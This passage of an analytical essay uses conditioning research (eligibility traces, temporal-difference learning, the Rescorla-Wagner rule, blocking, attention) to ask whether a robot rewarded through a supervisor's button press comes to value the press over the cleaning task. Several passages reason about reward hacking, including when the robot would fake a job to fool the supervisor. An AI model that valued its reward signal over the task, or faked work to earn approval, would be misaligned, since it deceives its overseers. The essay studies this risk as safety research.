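Even if the robot never touches the wire, every day it finishes a job, waits, and then sees the supervisor smile, reach for the button and press it. If reward changes the value of whatever happened recently, the press has an advantage over the task because it happens closer to the reward. The size of that advantage depends on how far back in time the reward's effect reaches.

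### A fading record of what just happened

An eligibility trace is a number that the learner keeps for each concept. It jumps to 1 when the concept becomes active, then shrinks by a constant factor at every step. When a prediction error arrives, the learner updates each concept by this rule:

change in value = step size × prediction error × trace

If a concept's trace has shrunk to 0.3 when the button is pressed, the concept gets 30% of the credit it would have got if it had been active at that moment. *SSCC TD*, a paper on temporal-difference models of conditioning, explains that the trace shrinks because the memory of the event fades and because the discount factor makes distant rewards count for less.

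Suppose the robot finishes the task 12 steps before the reward arrives. The supervisor smiles 3 steps before the reward, reaches for the button 2 steps before it, and presses the button 1 step before it. The table shows how much of each event's trace is left when the reward arrives.

| Event | Steps before reward | Trace left if it keeps 0.9 per step | Trace left if it keeps 0.5 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
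| Task finished | 12 | 0.28 | 0.0002 |
| Smile | 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Reach | 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Press | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The first reward gives the press about three times as much credit as the task under the slower decay, and about 2,000 times as much under the faster decay, which leaves the task with almost none.

A slow decay helps a builder who wants the robot to care about trash, but it also gives credit to everything else in the interval. If the robot backs away from the bin and turns its camera during those 12 steps, both movements get more credit than the task because they are more recent. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe the same trade-off with a baby who grasps at a bottle and succeeds on the third try. If the trace lasts much less than a second, the reward arrives too late to strengthen the successful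 grasp. If it lasts much longer, the two failed grasps gain nearly as much as the one that worked. Gerstner and colleagues conclude that a trace for learning simple actions should last between about 0.2 and 2 seconds.

### How value travels back to the task

Even with a short eligibility trace, the task eventually gains value, because temporal-difference learning passes value back one step at a time, from the button press to the reach, then to the smile and then to the bin.

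With no trace beyond the current step and the earlier step size of 0.5, the task's value stays at zero for 11 rounds and reaches half its final level on the 23rd. This assumes that the learner can tell the steps of the wait apart and give each its own value. The slower trace in the table makes learning much faster, since the first reward alone raises the task's value to 0.14.

In this simple case, the final values depend on the discount factor, not on the trace. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the press ends up worth 1, the reach 0.9, the smile 0.81 and the task 0.31. The earlier example gave the task a final value of 0.9 because only one step separated it from the moving hand. With a discount factor of 0.99, the task would be worth 0.90 even with the 12-step delay. So a learner whose trace fades quickly can still end up valuing the task almost as much as the press.

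Some evidence from rats suggests that events between a cue and an outcome help the cue get credit for the outcome. In *The serial blocking effect*, one group of rats received a cue, then an empty gap, then a shock. For another group, a different cue filled the gap. After the first day of training, the rats with the filled gap feared the first cue more. The experiment used fear instead of reward, but it suggests that when the supervisor is slow, the task could gain more value if the learner sees a smile, reach and press than if it sits through an empty wait of the same length. Byrnes's hidden press avoids the problem because the humans pause the learner, so it experiences no wait.

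However, value that reaches the task through prediction may make the task attractive only as a route to the press. On the first round the robot doesn't know that a press is coming, so any credit its trace delivers can go to its thoughts about trash. By the twentieth round it already expects the press as the wrapper falls. The value arriving at that moment could attach to "the trash is in the bin" or to "a press is on its way". If it attaches to the expected press, the robot will lose interest in trash as soon as it sees the supervisor unplug the button. If it attaches to the trash, the robot will carry on until the value fades over several unrewarded jobs.

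The length of the trace therefore affects early learning, even though it doesn't change the final numbers. A long trace gives the task some direct credit before the robot has learned to expect anything, while a short one gives it almost none until the expectation is in place. In Byrnes's suggested order, the supervisor gets the learner hooked on presses before assigning work, so the task misses that early credit. This is an inference from the learning rule, and nobody has tested it on a brain-like learner.

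### When the earlier event takes value from the later one

Coming last may help the press, but it can also be a weakness. In *Temporal primacy overrides prior training in serial compound conditioning*, Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham (1987) trained rabbits to close their inner eyelid in response to a tone or a light that came half a second before a brief shock near the eye. They then gave the rabbits a new cue, followed by the old cue and then the shock, 60 times a day for 12 days.

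Adding an earlier cue can weaken a cue that is closer to the outcome and was learned first. Rabbits trained for several days with one cue before a shock, and then a new cue was added ahead of it. When the new cue ended just as the old one began, responses to the old cue on its own fell from 75% of tests to 8%. With a one-second gap between the cues, they fell from 83% to 49%, and with a two-second gap, from 90% to 81%. Rabbits that kept getting only the old cue before the shock went on responding more than 90% of the time. Some of the rabbits in the no-gap group had learned the old cue poorly to begin with, but among the five that had learned it well, responses still fell from 92% to 13%.

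Kehoe and colleagues were testing Sutton and Barto's 1981 model, a forerunner of temporal-difference learning. The model predicts this kind of loss, and the trash room example shows why. Suppose the robot has already learned to value the supervisor's press at 1 and the task at 0. The robot now fills the bin one step before each press and can still see the full bin during the press. The discount factor is 0.9, and the value of each active concept changes by half the prediction error.

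When the press begins, the robot's predicted reward rises, and the full bin gets the credit because it was active just beforehand, so its value goes from 0 to 0.45. When the reward arrives, the full bin and the press are both active and predict a total of 1.45, but the reward is only 1. The error is −0.45, so each loses 0.225. On the next round, the full bin regains its loss when the press begins, but the press can't regain its own loss this way.

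| After this many rounds | "The bin is full" | "She presses the button" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The value of the full bin approaches 0.9, and the value of the press approaches 0.1. A robot with those values would have little interest in a press that came with an empty bin. This reverses the earlier result, in which the value of the press settled at 1. The only change is that the bin stays in the robot's mind until the reward arrives. The earlier arithmetic treated each moment as a single item, so the task and the press never had to share credit.

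The reversal is fragile. If the robot turns away from the bin and stops thinking about it, the bin no longer competes with the press for value. If the robot watches the full bin for eleven steps before the press instead of one, the bin loses a little value with each step of waiting, and the two concepts end up with roughly half each. If the supervisor also uses the button to reward washing-up, the press keeps regaining value on jobs where no bin is in sight.

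The rabbits also didn't quite match the model, which predicts that the new cue should gain what the old one lost. By the end, rabbits in the group with no gap responded to the new cue only about 5% of the time. They still responded to the whole sequence more than 90% of the time, mostly once the old cue had begun. One of several explanations Kehoe and colleagues consider is that the rabbits came to treat the combination as a cue in its own right. A robot that learned like this might value a press that follows a finished job much more than a clean floor or a press by itself. That would be better for the supervisor than a robot that valued presses alone, although she would still have to worry about what the robot counts as finished.

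### How long the trace lasts in a brain

Neuroscientists have measured traces of this kind at synapses, the connections between neurons. Gerstner and colleagues review a theory in which joint activity of two neurons sets a temporary flag at the synapse between them. The synapse then changes only if another signal, such as dopamine, arrives before the flag fades. Shindou and colleagues looked for such a flag in the mouse striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine (*A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*). They call the trace silent because it doesn't strengthen the synapse until dopamine acts on it.

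The best-known measurement of this timing comes from *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines* (2014), by Yagishita and colleagues. In slices of mouse brain, they used a laser to release a chemical signal onto single spines, the tiny bumps where a neuron receives input, while the neuron fired. They used another light to make nearby fibres release dopamine. The spines grew only when the dopamine came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the chemical signal and firing.

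According to Yagishita's thesis on these experiments, each bout of stimulation lasted about a second, and the dopamine began at one of seven times, from one second before the start of the bout to five seconds after it. Growth was greatest when the dopamine began 0.6 seconds after the start. It was reliably greater than growth without dopamine only at 0.6 seconds and one second, so the edges of the window are less certain than its middle. Gerstner and colleagues measure the delay from the end of the bout instead of the start, so by their measure the trace lasts about a second.

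If each step in the trash room takes a second, the press falls inside this window, the reach falls at its edge, and the smile and the task fall outside it. A learner with a trace like this would resemble the one in the faster column of the table, so the task would have to get nearly all its value through prediction.

Other parts of the brain keep longer traces. Gerstner and colleagues describe experiments on the cortex in which noradrenaline could strengthen a connection up to 5 seconds after the activity, but not after 10. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, dopamine could still do this after a minute. These traces differ so much that the brain is a poor guide for a builder, who would have to decide which one to copy.

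### Mice that repeated the neighbouring movements

Brain slices can't show how a short trace affects an animal's behavior. Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, tested this in mice that moved freely in a box. A wireless sensor recorded each mouse's movements, and software sorted them into more than 30 types. The researchers picked one type for each mouse and, whenever the mouse made that movement, stimulated its dopamine neurons with light for 0.6 seconds. This released dopamine much as sugar does in a hungry mouse.

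This is about as close as an animal experiment gets to Byrnes's hidden press. The mouse had no lever to push, no food to approach and nobody to watch, so no visible event came between the movement and the dopamine.

The 15 stimulated mice changed their behaviour after only 10 to 15 stimulations, while 10 control mice did not. At first, the chosen movement and similar ones became more frequent, and very different movements became rarer. Sequences that the mice tended to perform during the dopamine stimulation or in the 1.2 seconds before it also became more frequent, but those that tended to come afterwards did not. With more stimulation, the mice narrowed their behaviour down to the chosen movement.

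The speed of the change supports Byrnes's claim that a few rewards are enough to establish a desire, if a mouse's repeated movement counts as a sign of one. But the early lack of precision suggests that the desire may be imprecise at first. After a dozen presses, a robot might want to drop things near the bin, or to make the turn it usually makes just before reaching the bin. It would need more presses to narrow the desire to the action the supervisor means to reward.

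Tang and colleagues then made the stimulation depend on two movements in order, with any amount of time and any other movements in between. Fourteen of the 15 mice learned the sequence. Mice that naturally left a long interval between the two movements took more sessions to learn. They refined the later movement before the earlier one. Their performance tended to jump in sessions when the typical interval fell below about two to four seconds.

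As these mice repeated the later movement more often, the earlier one fell closer to the dopamine, where their short trace could credit it directly. A robot might similarly shorten the 12-step wait by bringing trash to the bin when the supervisor is already standing beside the button, which would give the task more credit. The supervisor could get the same effect by pressing sooner.

The comparison is limited because the mice were learning which of their own movements to repeat. The experiment had no external event that could receive the credit instead, as a visible button press might.

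### Traces that fit the usual delay

Sickness after eating shows that a trace need not favour the most recent event. People who feel sick tend to develop an aversion to what they tasted a few hours earlier, rather than to what they tasted a few seconds or a few days earlier. Bad food usually takes hours to cause nausea, so this timing makes sense. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) studied a possible mechanism in the insular cortex, a region that handles taste, where neurons stay in a special chemical state for several hours after they fire. (The nausea also attaches to tastes much more readily than to sights or sounds.)

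Engineers have used a similar idea to deal with slow human trainers. In TAMER, introduced by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in 2008, a person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval. People take time to react, so the program may be doing something else by the time the signal arrives. TAMER can divide each signal among the program's recent actions according to how likely it is that the person was reacting to each. An action from the last instant gets little credit because nobody could have responded to it so quickly. Deep TAMER, a 2018 successor by Garrett Warnell and colleagues, kept this approach and added a deep neural network so the program could learn from video game images.

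In the trash room example, the builder could also use this idea to keep the press from gaining value. Suppose the supervisor usually presses the button 10 to 14 seconds after the trash lands. The builder could let a reward give credit only to concepts that were active 10 to 14 seconds before it. The task would then get credit, while the smile, the reach and the press would get none, even though the robot had watched all of them. This would work badly if the supervisor's timing varied a lot, because credit would go to whatever the robot happened to be doing 10 to 14 seconds earlier.

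In TAMER, the task and the button press don't compete for credit. TAMER gives credit only to the program's own actions, so the sight of the trainer's hand moving can't gain value. It also treats the trainer's signal as a complete judgement of an action and doesn't add the value of what might come later, so value can't pass back from later events to earlier ones. The program learns to predict how the trainer will respond to each action. This prediction is close to the forecast of approval discussed earlier, and would include the trainer's mistakes.

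### Looking back from the reward

All the traces so far have a fixed timescale, however often rewards arrive. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed an account of dopamine in which the timescale adjusts. On their account, an animal learns by looking back from a reward to what came before it, instead of predicting forward from each cue. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, which compares theories of learning, explains that in this account the memory of an earlier event fades at a rate tied to the usual interval between rewards. Dopamine signals that one thing seems to cause another, rather than a prediction error, as in the standard theory.

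If the trace fades more slowly when rewards are less frequent, this could help the task considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that the trace falls to 37% of its strength over a tenth of the usual time between rewards. If the supervisor presses the button once a minute, a task finished 12 seconds before the reward has about 14% of its trace left when the reward arrives, and a press one second before has 85%. If she presses once every ten minutes, the task has 82% left and the press 98%. The press still has the stronger trace, but the 12-second wait makes little difference.

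Later work with mice suggests that the supervisor would lose little by pressing the button rarely. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. Over a fixed period, the total they learned didn't depend on the number of cue–reward pairings. If the same were true of the robot, six presses in an hour would teach it about as much as sixty. An ordinary temporal-difference learner has a fixed step size, so it would learn much more from sixty.

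Qian and colleagues challenged the retrospective account by giving animals extra rewards, which weakened the link between a cue and its reward. Extra rewards that came without warning weakened the link more than those with their own cue, which Qian and colleagues took as evidence that animals predict forward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly the same. Each extra reward with a cue would then help confirm the original link, so the result would also fit the retrospective account. The reply is reasonable, but it needs an additional assumption. An experiment in which the animals clearly distinguished the two cues would be a better test.

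Temporal-difference learning has difficulties as a theory of the brain. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes even suggested that no part of the brain uses it, although he has since warned that the article contains important errors. It is safer to assume that value spreads backward in a learner programmed to use the temporal-difference rule than in one that closely copies the brain.

The measurements at synapses don't show whether the timescale is fixed or adjustable. In Yagishita's experiments, the bouts of stimulation and the dopamine both came every ten seconds, so we can't tell whether a window of a second or two would widen if rewards came every ten minutes.

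## How reliability and competition between cues decide what keeps credit

The lamp in the trash room is on just before every reward, but also during all the hours when no reward comes. A cue that is present just before a reward can gain value, but whether it keeps that value depends on how well it predicts reward and on what else predicts the same reward.

In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS in Fear Conditioning* (1968), Robert Rescorla tested whether rats learn to fear a cue (the CS, or conditioned stimulus) because it coincides with shocks or because it predicts them. He taught 24 rats to press a lever for food, then removed the lever and gave them five two-hour sessions, each with twelve two-minute tones. One group got twelve brief shocks a session at random times, whether or not a tone was playing. A second group had the same schedule without the shocks that fell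 outside a tone, which left about 2.4 a session. A third group got 2.4 shocks a session at random times. Rescorla then returned the lever and played the tone, using a drop in pressing as the measure of fear. Only the second group slowed down. The first group had received as many shocks during the tone, but the tone didn't predict them because shocks were just as likely without it.

In a second experiment, with 80 rats in ten groups, Rescorla varied the chance of a shock during the tone and the chance of one without it. Whenever the two chances were equal, the rats learned little or no fear of the tone. Rats with a 10% chance of a shock during each tone and none outside it came to fear the tone much more than rats with a 40% chance at all times, even though they would have felt only about six shocks during tones over the whole training, compared with about 24 for the other group.

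A cue's contingency is the chance of reward when the cue is present minus the chance when it is absent. The supervisor's button press has the highest possible contingency. The finished task has a lower one if she overlooks some finished jobs or also presses the button for washing-up.

### Cues that compete

Wagner and colleagues (1968) found that a cue's value also depends on the other cues presented with it. They gave one group of animals a light together with one of two tones. Food always followed the light with the first tone and never followed the light with the second. For another group, food followed each combination half of the time. The light preceded food equally often in both groups, but the first group responded to it less when the experimenters tested it alone. Psychologists call this relative validity, since the response to the light was weaker only in the group where a tone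 predicted food better.

The robot is always in the same position as the first group. The finished task corresponds to the light, and the button press corresponds to the tone, which always predicts reward. The robot would be in the second group's position only if the button worked just some of the time.

In the blocking experiments that Leon Kamin described in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967), some rats learned about one cue before a second was added. The rats pressed a bar for food, and Kamin measured their fear of a cue by a ratio that is 0.50 when the cue has no effect on pressing and 0 when it stops pressing completely. Rats that got a noise and a light together before a shock eight times scored 0.05 when Kamin later tested the light alone. Rats that first got the noise alone before the shock 16 times, and then the same eight pairings with both cues, scored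 0.45 on the light. Rats that had never had the light before a shock scored almost the same, 0.44.

Kamin first guessed that the rats were too occupied with the noise to notice the light, but he gave up this idea after looking at 153 rats on the trial when the light first appeared. Their median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so the light had disturbed them a little. They had noticed it, but apparently learned nothing about it because the noise already predicted what was coming. The block was only partial if Kamin stopped the noise training early.

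Overshadowing can occur without earlier training on either cue. Pavlov reported that when he trained a weak cue and a strong one together, the weak one alone might produce no response. Kamin saw a milder effect in rats: every rat he trained from the start on the noise and light together feared each of them to some extent. Kamin also noticed from summaries of Pavlov's records that some of the dogs had already been trained with the stronger cue, so some of what Pavlov called overshadowing may have been blocking.

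### One rule for all of these

Rescorla and Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that covers most of these findings. In the form that Braun (2020) gives in *Rescorla-Wagner rule*, a set of lecture notes, the learner predicts reward by adding up the values of all the cues present:

prediction error = reward − sum of the values of the cues present

The value of each cue present then changes by that cue's learning rate times this error. The earlier decoy button calculations used this rule with a learning rate of one half for every cue.

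Suppose the rate is 0.1 for the task, meaning the robot's thought that the trash is in the bin, and 0.3 for the press, because a moving hand stands out more than a full bin. Suppose also that the thought is still active when the reward of 1 arrives. Four training histories then give very different results.

(a) *Every finished task brings a press and a reward.* The first error is 1, so the task gains 0.1 and the press 0.3. The next error is 0.6, so they gain 0.06 and 0.18. The press always gains three times as much, so the values settle at 0.25 for the task and 0.75 for the press. With no press in view, the task would have reached 1, and this loss of value to a competing cue is called overshadowing.

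(b) *One finished task in five brings no press and no reward.* On those occasions the task is present without the press, and the correct prediction is 0. The only values that predict correctly every time are 0 for the task and 1 for the press, and the rule moves the cues' values towards these.

(c) *The supervisor hides the press until the task is fully valued, then lets the robot see it.* By then the task has a value of 1 and the press has a value of 0. The values already sum to 1, so there is no error and the press gains nothing however often the robot sees it, an effect called blocking.

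(d) *After (c), she starts to withhold the press and the reward on one job in five.* Each time, the task is present without reward and loses a tenth of its value. On the jobs that follow, the prediction is slightly too low, and the press receives three quarters of the correction. The end point is the same as in (b).

| Finished jobs | (b) Task | (b) Press | (d) Task | (d) Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
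| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Case (d) is a problem for a builder who hopes to hide the press early on and stop hiding it later. The task's head start protects it only as long as the supervisor makes no mistakes, and supervisors do make mistakes. Kamin's rats suggest that a blocked cue can quickly start to affect behavior. When he added the light to the noise and stopped the shocks, the rats' suppression ratio rose to 0.31 by the second trial, compared with 0.02 for rats that got the noise alone without shocks.

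The rule also suggests a remedy. If the supervisor shakes her head whenever she withholds a press, and the robot learns about the head-shake at the same rate as the press, the head-shake can take on a negative value that cancels the task's positive one. The task's value then no longer has to fall to 0. In (b) the values settle at 0.2 for the task, 0.8 for the press and −0.2 for the head-shake. In (d) they settle at 0.8, 0.2 and −0.8, so the task keeps most of its lead. This works only if she knows that she is withholding a reward, because a job she overlooks gets no head-shake.

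That result shows a weakness in the rule, because Wagner and colleagues' second tone plays the same part as the head-shake. The rule reproduces the result if animals learn faster from food than from its absence, but if they learn equally fast from both, it gives the light the same value in both groups. For the robot, slower learning from missing rewards would make the values in the table take longer to settle, but the final values in (b) and (d) would be the same.

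### Fifteen failures to find blocking

Case (c) depends on blocking, which has proved harder to produce than textbooks imply. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, by Maes, Boddez and colleagues, reports 15 experiments on mice and rats in three laboratories, using both food and shock. The experiments were meant only to find a dependable procedure for studying how blocking works, but none produced a significant effect. Taken together, the results were about eight times more likely if there was no blocking than if there was.

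Their last experiment copied a published study exactly, using 60 rats. Half had first learned that cue A led to food, and the other half that a different cue, B, did. All the rats then got A together with a new cue, X. The rats trained on A responded more to A than the others did, but both groups responded equally little to X.

Different comparison groups may explain part of the gap with earlier work. Kamin's comparison rats had no training before the noise and light came on together, whereas Maes and colleagues gave theirs equal training with another cue. They think some published reports of blocking used comparisons too weak to establish it, and that few failures to find blocking may have reached journals.

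Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that most of these results were to be expected. In ten of the experiments, the old and new cues belonged to the same sense (both were sounds, for instance). Several newer theories hold that animals tend to treat similar cues as a single whole, so what an animal knows about one cue may transfer poorly to the whole or to the other cue. In three more experiments, the comparison animals hardly responded to the new cue, so these experiments could not have shown blocking. The remaining two used mice. For those, Soto pointed to *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* (Sanderson, Jones and Austen, 2016), which found that a light could block a sound in mice only if training with the light continued well after the mice had apparently finished learning about it.

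In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues answered that other researchers have often found blocking with two cues from one sense. They argued that a theory that rules this out would therefore be wrong, and that a theory that allows either result didn't predict their failures to find blocking. They also estimated that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting an effect of normal size. If so, the chance that all ten would miss it was at most about six in a million. But they took the normal size from published studies, and if journals favour large effects, the true chance of detection was lower.

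Both sides accept that blocking is real, but they disagree about whether anyone can predict when it will happen. Maes and colleagues make the stronger case on that point, because Soto's account needs an extra assumption about how completely the animals merged the two cues, which nobody had specified beforehand. Soto is right, though, that theories of competition never rested on blocking alone. They also rest on Rescorla's result and on relative validity, which are closer to what drives (b).

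A builder who programs the Rescorla-Wagner rule into a learner will get blocking, because it follows from the rule's arithmetic, but one who copies an animal brain may not. In the trash room, the robot sees both the bin and the hand, a kind of pairing that Soto expects to weaken blocking. The press could then gain value in (c) even if every reward arrived on time.

The finished task would also keep more value in other cases where cues compete less. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list conditions that reduce overshadowing in animals, including long training and a weak contingency between the cues and the outcome. After thousands of jobs under such conditions, a robot might value the finished task at more than the 0.25 it gets in (a).

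### Order in time, and knowing why

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats all the cues before a reward as simultaneous. But the trash lands before the hand moves, and under temporal-difference learning this order changes (b) a great deal. In the earlier example, the bin fills one step before the press and stays in the robot's memory, and the discount factor is 0.9. If one job in five goes unrewarded, the values settle at roughly 0.71 for the task and 0.29 for the press. The task still loses value on the missed jobs, but it regains most of that value over the jobs where the press begins.

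If the robot is no longer thinking about the bin by the time the hand moves, the value of the press settles at 1 and the value of the task at 0.72, which is the chance of a press times the discount. The task's value is then almost entirely a forecast of the press.

The rule also contains no world model, so it treats an unrewarded job only as an error of a certain size. A robot with a world model might see that the supervisor was on the phone, conclude that she would have pressed the button otherwise, and learn to expect no reward during phone calls. Her calls would then keep the task from losing value, as the head-shake does. A robot that understood its situation could even revalue an old cue after learning something new about the button, without receiving any more rewards. The same understanding could also lower the task's value, because the robot would know that finished jobs lead to reward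 only through the button press.

### Reward for the goal 99.5% of the time

A reader raised a version of this problem in a discussion of Turner's 2022 essay. In the reader's example, reward goes with reaching the goal 99.5% of the time and with pressing the button every time. Turner replied that his arguments would hold even if the goal went unrewarded half of the time, though training might be slower. He added that the button's perfect correlation with reward made no difference unless the agent happened to press it early in training.

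This seems right for the model-free learners that Turner had in mind. Picking up trash is still the robot's best option if it leads to reward 99.5% of the time, and if the robot never touches the button, there is no button-pressing to reinforce.

A brain-like learner can gain a desire for the press by watching somebody else do it, so keeping the button out of its reach doesn't rule this out. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule with the rates used above, the task loses a tenth of its value with each unrewarded job, and the jobs that follow restore a quarter of that loss. The task therefore keeps 92.5% of its value after each unrewarded job and loses half after about nine. If one job in five goes unrewarded, that takes about 45 jobs. If one in 200 does, it takes about 1,800, or six months for a robot that does ten jobs a day. Turner's "slower" also applies here, but to the task's loss of value.

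Mistakes in the robot's favour lower the task's value by the same amount. If the supervisor presses the button for a job the robot didn't finish, the press occurs without the task and gains value. The next few jobs then bring less reward than the robot expects, and the task again ends up with 92.5% of the value it had.

The order of events changes which concept keeps credit. The table gives the final values of the task and the press under three assumptions about what the robot is representing when the reward arrives.

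| | Every job rewarded | 199 jobs in 200 | Four jobs in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and press come to mind together | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 and 1, very slowly | 0 and 1 |
| Task comes first and stays in mind | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.71 and 0.29 |
| Task comes first and has left the mind by the press | 0.90 and 1 | 0.90 and 1 | 0.72 and 1 |

In the lower two rows, half a percent of exceptions makes no visible difference. Turner's answer holds in both, although in the last row the robot prefers the button press to the clean floor, as it would with perfect rewards. The robot's thoughts in the second before the reward matter much more than whether the supervisor is right 99.5% or 100% of the time.

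The reader also suggested an experiment in a simple grid world. An agent does an easy task near its starting point. Later, in a distant corner, an automatic system sets a row of buttons, and only their final pattern determines the reward. The pattern matches the agent's success 99% of the time and is random otherwise. The reader expected an ordinary model-free agent to learn the task and leave the buttons alone, provided that a wrong setting usually lost it a lot of reward. The reader also expected a fair share of agents with a learned model to discover the buttons, and thought an agent designed to explore, such as Agent57, which DeepMind built for Atari games, would probably master them to collect the last 1%. Turner said he would predict roughly the same, but he doubted that an agent like Agent57 would really be optimizing reward in the cases his essay was about.

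The experiment would measure whether an agent finds and uses the buttons, which depends on how much it explores and how much it can gain. An agent could value the right pattern highly and still never walk to the corner. To learn what it values, the experimenter would have to let it watch the buttons change during training, then offer it a choice between the finished task and the pattern, each without the other.

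### The poisoned brownies

Even a robot that would choose the button press may still care somewhat about the task. In Byrnes's dialogue, the pessimist describes a plate of brownies with a sign saying they are poisoned. You don't eat them, although you have enjoyed brownies like these all your life. This puzzles the pessimist, because temporal-difference learning should make a thing attractive if it often comes before reward, even if not always. For example, Byrnes still feels an urge to check his phone for "likes", although there are often none.

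The pessimist first explained the brownies by saying that your value function has worked out the relevant causes, but later admits that this was sloppy. In the optimist's simpler account, you still feel an urge to eat a brownie, but the thought of eating it now brings with it the thought of dying in pain. If the brownie is worth 1 and the painful death −100, the plan scores −99. The sign changed what you expect to happen without changing the value of the brownie itself.

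In the trash room, a value can be too small to change one choice but large enough to change another. The robot from (a) puts 0.25 on the task and 0.75 on the press, so it would accept a press for leaving the trash on the floor. If it can tell real work from a fake that would fool the supervisor, and both would earn a press, the real job is worth 1 and the fake 0.75. The robot would then do the job properly unless faking it saved effort worth more than 0.25. It would pick up the wrapper by the door but might fake picking up the one behind the radiator, which is harder to reach. After 100 jobs of the kind in (b), the task is worth only 0.05, so the robot would cheat to save a fifth as much effort.

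The pessimist points out that blocking is a counterexample to the idea that whatever comes before reward becomes attractive, and the optimist agrees. This limits how much the brownie example can reassure a builder. Brownies kept their full value because nothing else had predicted their taste better over a lifetime of eating them. But a finished task competes with the button press to predict reward on every job, so it may have little value left by the time a vote comes.

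## How attention and prior bias decide which concept is credited

A finished task and a button press can compete for credit only if the robot has both in mind when the reward arrives. Often it won't, because it may already be looking for the next wrapper or be too busy with a stiff bin lid to see the supervisor press the button.

Byrnes's first approximation of how a brain assigns credit is "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit", as one would expect if the value function takes only the current thought as input. People don't choose where the credit goes, so someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may come to think more fondly of hard work, or of the lucky underwear they had on.

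Which concept is credited depends heavily on what "right now" means. Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's television show, when somebody punches him in the back. His attention jumps to the punch, and his brain also assigns blame for the pain. If his brain assigned blame before his attention moved, it would blame the television show, and he would expect a pain in his back whenever he thought about the show. He believes the brain mostly moves attention first, though the show may get a little of the blame.

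### A robot too busy to look up

Suppose the robot is pulling a wrapper out from behind the radiator when the supervisor, pleased with its previous job, presses the button. If the learner assigns credit at once, the credit goes to thoughts about the wrapper. If it waits for the robot's attention to move, as in the case of the punch, the credit goes to whatever the robot notices next.

When you are punched, you know where to look because the pain has a location, but a number arriving along a wire has no location and needn't feel like anything. So a builder might let any large prediction error interrupt the robot and make it look around for the cause. The robot would then probably see the supervisor with her finger on the button. The same delay that keeps you from blaming the television show would keep the robot from crediting the wrapper.

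Once the robot expects a press after each job, it may look up before the reward arrives, and the press will then be in its mind even if nothing interrupts it. A supervisor who wants the robot to value the work therefore has another reason to press early, ideally as the gripper opens over the bin.

### Where people look and what they learn

*Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (Leong, Radulescu and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect in 25 people. On each trial, a participant chose one of three pictures, each combining a face, a landmark and a tool. Only one of these categories mattered in any game. If it was tools, choosing the picture with the wrench might earn a reward 75% of the time, and choosing either of the others 25%. The rule changed every 25 trials. The researchers used eye tracking and brain scans to estimate how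 much attention participants gave each category.

They then compared four models of the choices. The simplest gave every feature of the chosen picture an equal share of the credit. In the model that best fit the choices of 21 of the 25 people, attention affected both the prediction and the learning. The learning part works like the eligibility-trace rule, with attention in place of the trace.

The button press gains more value if attention affects the robot's predictions as well as its learning. Suppose the robot attends only to the task for its first three rewards, with a step size of 0.5, so the task's value rises to 0.875. For the next three, it attends only to the supervisor's hand pressing the button. If attention affects only learning, the task still predicts most of the reward, which leaves little for the press to predict, and the press's value reaches only 0.11. If attention also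 affects prediction, the task no longer contributes to the prediction, and the press's value rises to 0.875 as well. The robot then values both, and its choice depends on which one it is attending to.

Leong and colleagues also found that learning steers attention. On 61% of trials, people attended most to the category containing the feature they valued most. This rose to 72% when their attention was most concentrated. A hand that has gained a little value could therefore draw the robot's gaze and receive more of the credit for the next reward.

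The participants chose where to look, so those who had worked out the rule might have looked in the right place, though that isn't the whole explanation because the best model also won in games that people never learned. *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture* (Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it reports an experiment that controlled attention. In it, 153 people searched for a diamond among circles, one of which was usually coloured. One colour meant that a fast answer would earn ten times as many points, but nobody told them this. After a few of the trials, half the participants had to report the circle's colour and the other half which side it had been on.

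People who reported colour came to find the high-reward colour more distracting than the low-reward one. It slowed them by an extra 10.4 milliseconds. For people who reported location, the extra delay was 1.2 milliseconds, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. People who knew more about the link between colour and points were also more distracted, but this knowledge didn't explain the gap between the groups. A coloured circle of either kind slowed both groups, so both had noticed it. The gap seems to have depended on whether people kept the circle's colour in mind.

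A robot might likewise see something move by the wall and give no value to "she is pressing the button", because it never thought of the movement that way. This is only an analogy, since the experiment measured distraction, not desire. Participants were asked about the circle after the points appeared, so they had to remember its colour while the reward arrived. Similarly, if the supervisor sometimes asked the robot, just after a press, what it had put in the bin, the robot would have a reason to keep the bin in mind until she asked.

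*The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations* (Vartak, Jeurissen and colleagues, 2017) also found that people learned by trial and error how to respond to a feature only if they attended to it.

### Credit that ignores what the learner knows

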